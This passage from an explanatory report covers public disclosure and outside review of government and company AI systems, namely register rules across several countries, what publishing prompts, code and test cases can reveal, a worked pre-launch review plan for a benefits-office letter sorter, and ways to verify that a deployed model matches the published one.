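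Delayed release is useful when a rule changes often, but it also delays the discovery of errors. The two invented readers of the letter sorter's prompt cut the average wait for finding a vague instruction from 20 months to 6.7. If the office published the prompt a year late, the average would be about 12.7 months. That assumes the instruction stays in use after publication, when people could start to game it. If the office replaced each prompt before releasing it, outsiders could help people already harmed by its errors, but could prevent new harm only where the next version repeated them.

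Vetted access lets reviewers examine cutoffs and weights while a rule is in use. The reviewers might still miss what an outsider with different experience would notice, such as the contradiction about hospital equipment in the VA script. An office could reduce this problem by choosing a welfare adviser and a former claimant as reviewers, as well as a programmer. It should also avoid reviewers who stand to gain from individual decisions, because they would know the rule and have a reason to game it.

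## What would disclosure of a government or company AI system make possible?

An office could already give reviewers its whole AI pipeline, but few rules require it to. As of late 2026, the main disclosure rules in the UK, the United States, Canada, France and the European Union mostly call for descriptions, and none clearly requires a public body to publish its prompts.

| Rule | Code | Prompts | Exact model version | Test results |
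|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK transparency standard | Not required | Not required | Has a field for it | Has a field; the office chooses the measures |
| US AI inventories | A link, if the code is already open | No field | No field | Whether testing took place, for high-impact tools in use |
| US code-sharing law | May stay private | Unclear | Not required | Not required |
| Canada's directive | Released if the government owns it, with exceptions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | An expert review or a summary, except for the lowest-risk systems |
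| French law | On request, with exceptions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No general duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not public | Not public | Only what identifies the system | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use |

### Records in the UK and inventories in the US

DWP's description of its letter tool and DSIT's description of Consult are both records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires central government bodies to publish a record for tools in pilot or full use that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public. Officials can omit details or make them less specific for reasons such as security, commercial secrecy and the risk that people would game the tool.

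By April 2026 the government had published 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. These covered every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025, but not the tools of the public bodies attached to those departments. Murray (2026), a technology minister, told Parliament in *Government Departments* that there is no central count of AI tools in use, so the share of all tools that the records cover is unknown. The standard is policy rather than law, and the government enforces it by requiring a team to promise a record before it receives money for a tool. A tool that staff build without new funding could therefore escape the check.

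US agencies list their uses of AI once a year under instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the federal budget office. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) forbids them to withhold an entry just to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. But it lets them report some common commercial uses together, such as sorting incoming emails, unless a use is high-impact. A use counts as high-impact only when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. A US benefits office might therefore put an off-the-shelf letter sorter that leaves decisions to staff in the group of common uses, and the public might learn only that the office sorts its mail with AI.

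Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in the 2025 inventories. Over 85% of the high-impact tools in use lacked some required risk information. The inventories also leave out AI that DOGE deployed, presumably including the VA contract script.

Several agencies changed their entries around an April 2026 deadline for meeting safety rules, and some removed the high-impact label, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. FedScoop reports that the Department of Energy removed the label from two AI tools at a national laboratory, including versions of Microsoft's Copilot, so the rules on managing risk no longer applied to them.

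Two other US rules concern code. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) directs agencies to release their AI code as open source "where practicable", but one of its exceptions covers any identifiable risk to an agency's operations. Congress's *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024) requires agencies to share custom code with other federal employees, but the public gets only basic facts about the code, such as the contract number and a link that may lead to a private page.

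That law defines source code as commands in a programming language, so a prompt in English may not count, though the law also covers other files that an agency needs to run the code. It applies to work that federal employees did from late June 2025 onward, so it doesn't cover the VA script, which was written earlier. Congress's audit office must report by December 23, 2026 on how well the law is working.

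### Canada, France and the EU

The 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment before a system goes into use. For all but the lowest-risk systems, they must also consult a qualified expert and publish the review or a summary. Departments should release custom code that the government owns, but they can restrict who may see it. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that a significant change calls for a new assessment.

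Compliance with the directive is hard to judge. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had listed about 300 uses of AI in Canadian government, while the official website had 18 impact assessments. But many of the 300 probably fell outside the directive, which covers only systems that help make decisions about people or organizations.

French law treats source code as an administrative document, which anyone may request. Once a larger public body gives code to one person, it generally has to put the code online, whereas Spain's BOSCO ruling gives the code only to Civio. French public bodies also have to publish the main rules of algorithms they use in decisions about individuals. The law has exceptions, including one for the security of computer systems.

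Requests for code can take years and produce old versions. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published its analysis of two models that France's family benefits agency had used to choose which households to check. The code showed that a low income raised a household's suspicion score. But the agency had stopped using both models by then, and it refused to release the current one in case doing so helped fraudsters.

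The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, including those that assess who is eligible for benefits. The owner has to register such a system before use and briefly describe its purpose, inputs and logic. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for this kind of system. Either way, the database is too new to provide much evidence about compliance.

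### What regulators can see

Regulators can demand more than the public sees. Under the AI Act, a national regulator can get the documentation and the training and test data of a high-risk system. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to check compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. The regulator must keep all of this confidential.

Canadian departments must keep the right to test a supplier's proprietary software and to bring in outside auditors. In the United States, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) allows agencies to ask the seller of a language model for its system prompts and bias test results, which the agency doesn't have to publish. These powers help find errors only when an official decides to use them and has staff who understand the material.

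### Has a register entry exposed an error?

The UK government's guidance for officials, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), lists spotting problems early as a benefit of publishing a record. But *Designing transparency for government AI* gives no example of an outsider who found an error in a tool by reading its record. Neither do Brookings or FedScoop in their reviews of the US inventories. It may still have happened, since someone could email an office and get a correction that was never announced.

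Outsiders have found faults in the registers themselves. Brookings noticed that some agencies had listed programming languages as uses of AI. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy under President Biden, told FedScoop that the VA had published less about its safeguards for veterans in 2025 than a year earlier. She could not have made that comparison without the earlier entries.

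Published code has a better record, as Swiss Post's voting system showed, but it may need to come with other material. France's tax office published the code of its income tax program in 2016 after a legal fight, but held back one part for security reasons. Without that part, outsiders couldn't fully reproduce people's tax bills. The published code attracted the researchers Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko, but they needed vetted access to finish their work. The office later worked with them and let them check their results against its private test cases. They built a new tool for translating the tax code into a working program, and by 2021 the office was moving to it.

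### What each part would reveal

An office can choose what to publish part by part:

| Part | What an outsider could detect | Main risk | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Dropped pages, reversed conditions, steps missing from the official description | An attacker finds a vulnerability first | Publish after a security review, without network details |
| Prompts | Undefined terms, contradictions with the office's policy | People test misleading letters on a copy | Publish the full wording, mark any removals and limit what the model can do |
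| Model version and settings | An outdated model, an unannounced change, a badly chosen threshold | Copying the tool or aiming just past a cutoff | Publish the version; show a sensitive threshold to vetted reviewers |
| Change history | When a fault began, or a repair that somebody later undid | A security fix points to a flaw still in use elsewhere | Publish security changes after installing them |
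| Test cases with synthetic (invented) data | Untested situations, wrong "correct" answers | The owner tunes the tool to pass the known tests | Keep a second set private and publish the score |
| Error logs | Faults that keep returning, slow repairs | Private details, unrepaired weaknesses | Publish monthly totals by type and hide very small numbers |
| Appeal outcomes | Rules or groups for which officials often reverse decisions | Identifying a claimant, misreading the totals | Publish totals by reason, with the numbers of decisions and appeals |

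The change history, which is easy to overlook, can show when an error began. If the letter sorter started dropping the eleventh page of long letters on March 3, the office needs that date to work out whose letters to read again.

Appeal figures need the total number of decisions beside them. Suppose an office makes 10,000 decisions, 200 people appeal and 80 win. The success rate is 40%, but if every successful appeal corrected a mistake, these figures show only that at least 0.8% of all decisions were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because many people never appeal. The letter sorter makes no decisions, so its closest equivalent to appeal figures is the number of letters that staff had to forward to another team.

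### Thirty days before use

Suppose that the benefits office plans to switch on its letter sorter on June 1. On May 2 it publishes:

- the code, prompt and settings that it intends to use, with the exact model version
- its policy on vulnerable claimants and a list of what each team handles
- 600 invented letters, with the correct labels and the labels the sorter gave
- a test page where anyone can paste an invented letter and see the result
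- a short account of its testing, the faults it knows about and the points at which staff check the results
- a record of every change since testing began.

Testing the tool on 600 invented letters will probably expose an error that affects 1 letter in 200, if they resemble real letters. A welfare adviser who can't program can use the test page to try the tool. The page should carry a warning not to paste in real letters.

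A month is too short to rely on people who happen to visit the page. In the earlier example, staff and two volunteer readers together found a particular fault at a rate of 0.15 a month. Their chance of finding it before launch is:

1 − e^(−0.15) ≈ 14%

The office therefore pays four outsiders to examine the package: a programmer, a security tester, a welfare adviser and a former claimant. If each finds the fault at an invented rate of 0.4 a month, the combined rate rises to 1.75 a month and the chance of finding it within a month rises to 83%. But a former claimant might have no chance of finding a code bug, and a security tester might not notice an insulting or confusing question. For many faults, only one or two of the four would add much to the chance of discovery.

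Before May 2, the office also runs AI agents on the files so that the outsiders don't spend time on faults it could have found for a few dollars. It invites disability groups and debt advisers to take part, along with its own mailroom staff, who already know which letters are hard to sort.

### Reports, replies and rewards

People use a short form to report what the letter contained, what the sorter did and what it should have done. The test page adds the version automatically. People can report anonymously, because claimants may worry that a complaint will affect their benefits. They report security flaws to a separate private address, and the office publishes the flaws after they are fixed.

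The office acknowledges each report within two working days and gives a decision with reasons within ten. A public list shows every report and its outcome, except unrepaired security flaws. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can ask an official outside the project for a second opinion, and that official can also postpone the launch. By June 1, each confirmed fault must be repaired or on a published list of known problems. The office doesn't launch the system with a known fault that could hide a letter from someone in danger.

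Rewards can attract people who would otherwise have no reason to look for errors. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence of bias in the program that cropped photos on its site. It had published the code and the trained model, and it gave entrants about a week. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won by altering computer-generated faces to show that the program tended to favor slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned ones. Another entrant found that it favored Latin script over Arabic.

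These discoveries still came late. Users had noticed signs of racial bias in September 2020 just by posting pictures, and Twitter was already moving away from automatic cropping when the contest began. A similar contest before launch could have been more useful.

Curl's experience shows that cash rewards also attract junk reports. The benefits office could limit these by paying only when someone submits a letter that anyone can run on the test page and explains which written policy the result breaks. It might pay £100 for an ordinary fault and £1,000 for one that could leave someone in danger, up to a total of £10,000. It should pay only once for each kind of fault, or someone could find one phrase that triggers an error and claim a reward for a hundred versions of it.

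### The staff it would take

These are rough estimates for the first launch, assuming 40 reports and a working day of 7.5 hours:

| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Remove private details and check security | 6 |
| Write the public description | 1 |
| Write, label and check 600 letters | 20 |
| Build the test page and report form | 5 |
| Paid outside review | 30 |
| Answer 40 reports | 11 |
| Repair faults and rerun the tests | 10 |
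| Coordinate the work | 10 |
| Total | 93 |

The description takes the least time. The UK government says that most teams need three to five hours to write an ATRS record once they have the information. Together, the test letters take much longer, at 15 minutes each to write and check. The 30 days of outside review include 13 for the programmer, the average that Brodeur's teams spent on a study, and 17 split among the other three reviewers.

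At £500 a day, the work would cost about £46,500, plus up to £10,000 in rewards. If a news story brought in 200 reports instead of 40, answering them would take 53 days instead of 11, assuming two people still spent an hour on each. The office could save some of that time by having a program rerun each submitted letter and reject reports whose results it can't reproduce.

After launch, somebody would have to answer reports, publish the monthly figures and rerun the tests after each change. That might take a day or two a week. An urgent repair shouldn't wait 30 days, but the office could publish it as soon as it goes live.

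### Errors that would remain

The sorter would probably still make mistakes with real letters, especially handwritten ones that the scanning software misreads before they reach the model. People who can't write clearly in English are also less likely to use the test page.

Most rare errors would go undetected. If the sorter mishandles 1 letter in 10,000, the 600 test letters have only about a 6% chance of including an example. During the first month, the office could have staff read 100 randomly chosen real letters a day and compare their labels with the sorter's. That would give about 3,000 comparisons and a 26% chance of seeing such an error. The public can't do this check because the letters are private, but the office could publish the totals.

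Even a perfect review in May would miss faults that arise after June 1. For example, the office might close a team and forget to update the prompt, or staff might come to trust the daily list of urgent letters and stop looking at the other letters.

### When a company owns the system

Companies have a stronger reason than governments to keep parts of a system secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes steps to protect. Publishing a trade secret permanently ends that protection, but showing it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement usually doesn't.

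Outsiders don't always need the parts of an AI system that competitors most want. A model's weights may have cost millions to produce, but a welfare adviser could do little with them and would learn much more from the prompt and test results, which are cheaper to make. A company could therefore publish the prompt and test results, keep the weights private, and let vetted auditors examine everything else.

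Trade secrets affect government systems too, since many come from suppliers. Brookings reports that contractors helped build 72% of the US federal AI uses in full operation for which this information is available. The UK government says that suppliers should accept the openness its standard requires, and that public bodies should state this when they invite bids. A benefits office could use the same invitation to ask for publication of the prompt and test results. If it asks only after signing the contract, the supplier can refuse or charge extra.

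A 30-day wait is also impractical for a product that changes every week. If outsiders need three weeks to review a version that lasts only two, they will finish after it has been replaced. A company could publish each change when it goes live, show what changed and keep older versions available for testing. It could reserve longer notice for major changes to systems that affect jobs, loans or medical care.

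Companies also test different versions on different users at the same time, so one customer may see an error that another can't reproduce, even though both have read the same published prompt. Each answer should carry a version number that the customer can include in an error report.

### Is the published version the one in use?

A version number is only a label, so outsiders still have to trust the owner. A hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file, partly solves this problem because changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. If the benefits office publishes the hash of its prompt on May 2, it can't rewrite the prompt later and claim that it never changed.

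However, the office could publish one prompt and run another. To check, an auditor could visit without warning, calculate the hash of the files on the working system and compare it with the published hash. This would take little time and wouldn't require the auditor to read any claimant's letters.

The auditor also has to choose the right thing to hash. If xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts is right, a hash of the official prompt file could have matched throughout the incident, because the old instructions came from other code. A hash of all the instructions the model received would have revealed the difference.

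Apple has built a stronger check into Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of the AI requests from its phones and computers. The hardware in each server measures the software running on it and signs the result. An iPhone sends a request only if that software appears in a public log, and researchers can inspect the listed software. People still have to trust Apple's hardware, and Apple designed the system to protect privacy rather than to prove that answers are correct. A benefits office that rents a model could use this method only if the supplier offered it.

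Outsiders can sometimes use a system's answers to test whether it runs the model its provider claims. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had released. Eleven of the services gave measurably different answers. Some companies may have compressed the model to save money. The test can show that the answers differ, but not what the company changed or whether the answers are worse.

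This method needs a trustworthy copy for comparison, which the public doesn't have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. For the letter sorter, outsiders could send the 600 invented letters through the test page every month and look for changes in the labels. But the test page might not run the same version as the mailroom. The office could test the mailroom's version by mixing a few of the auditor's invented letters into the real post, without anyone knowing which they are.
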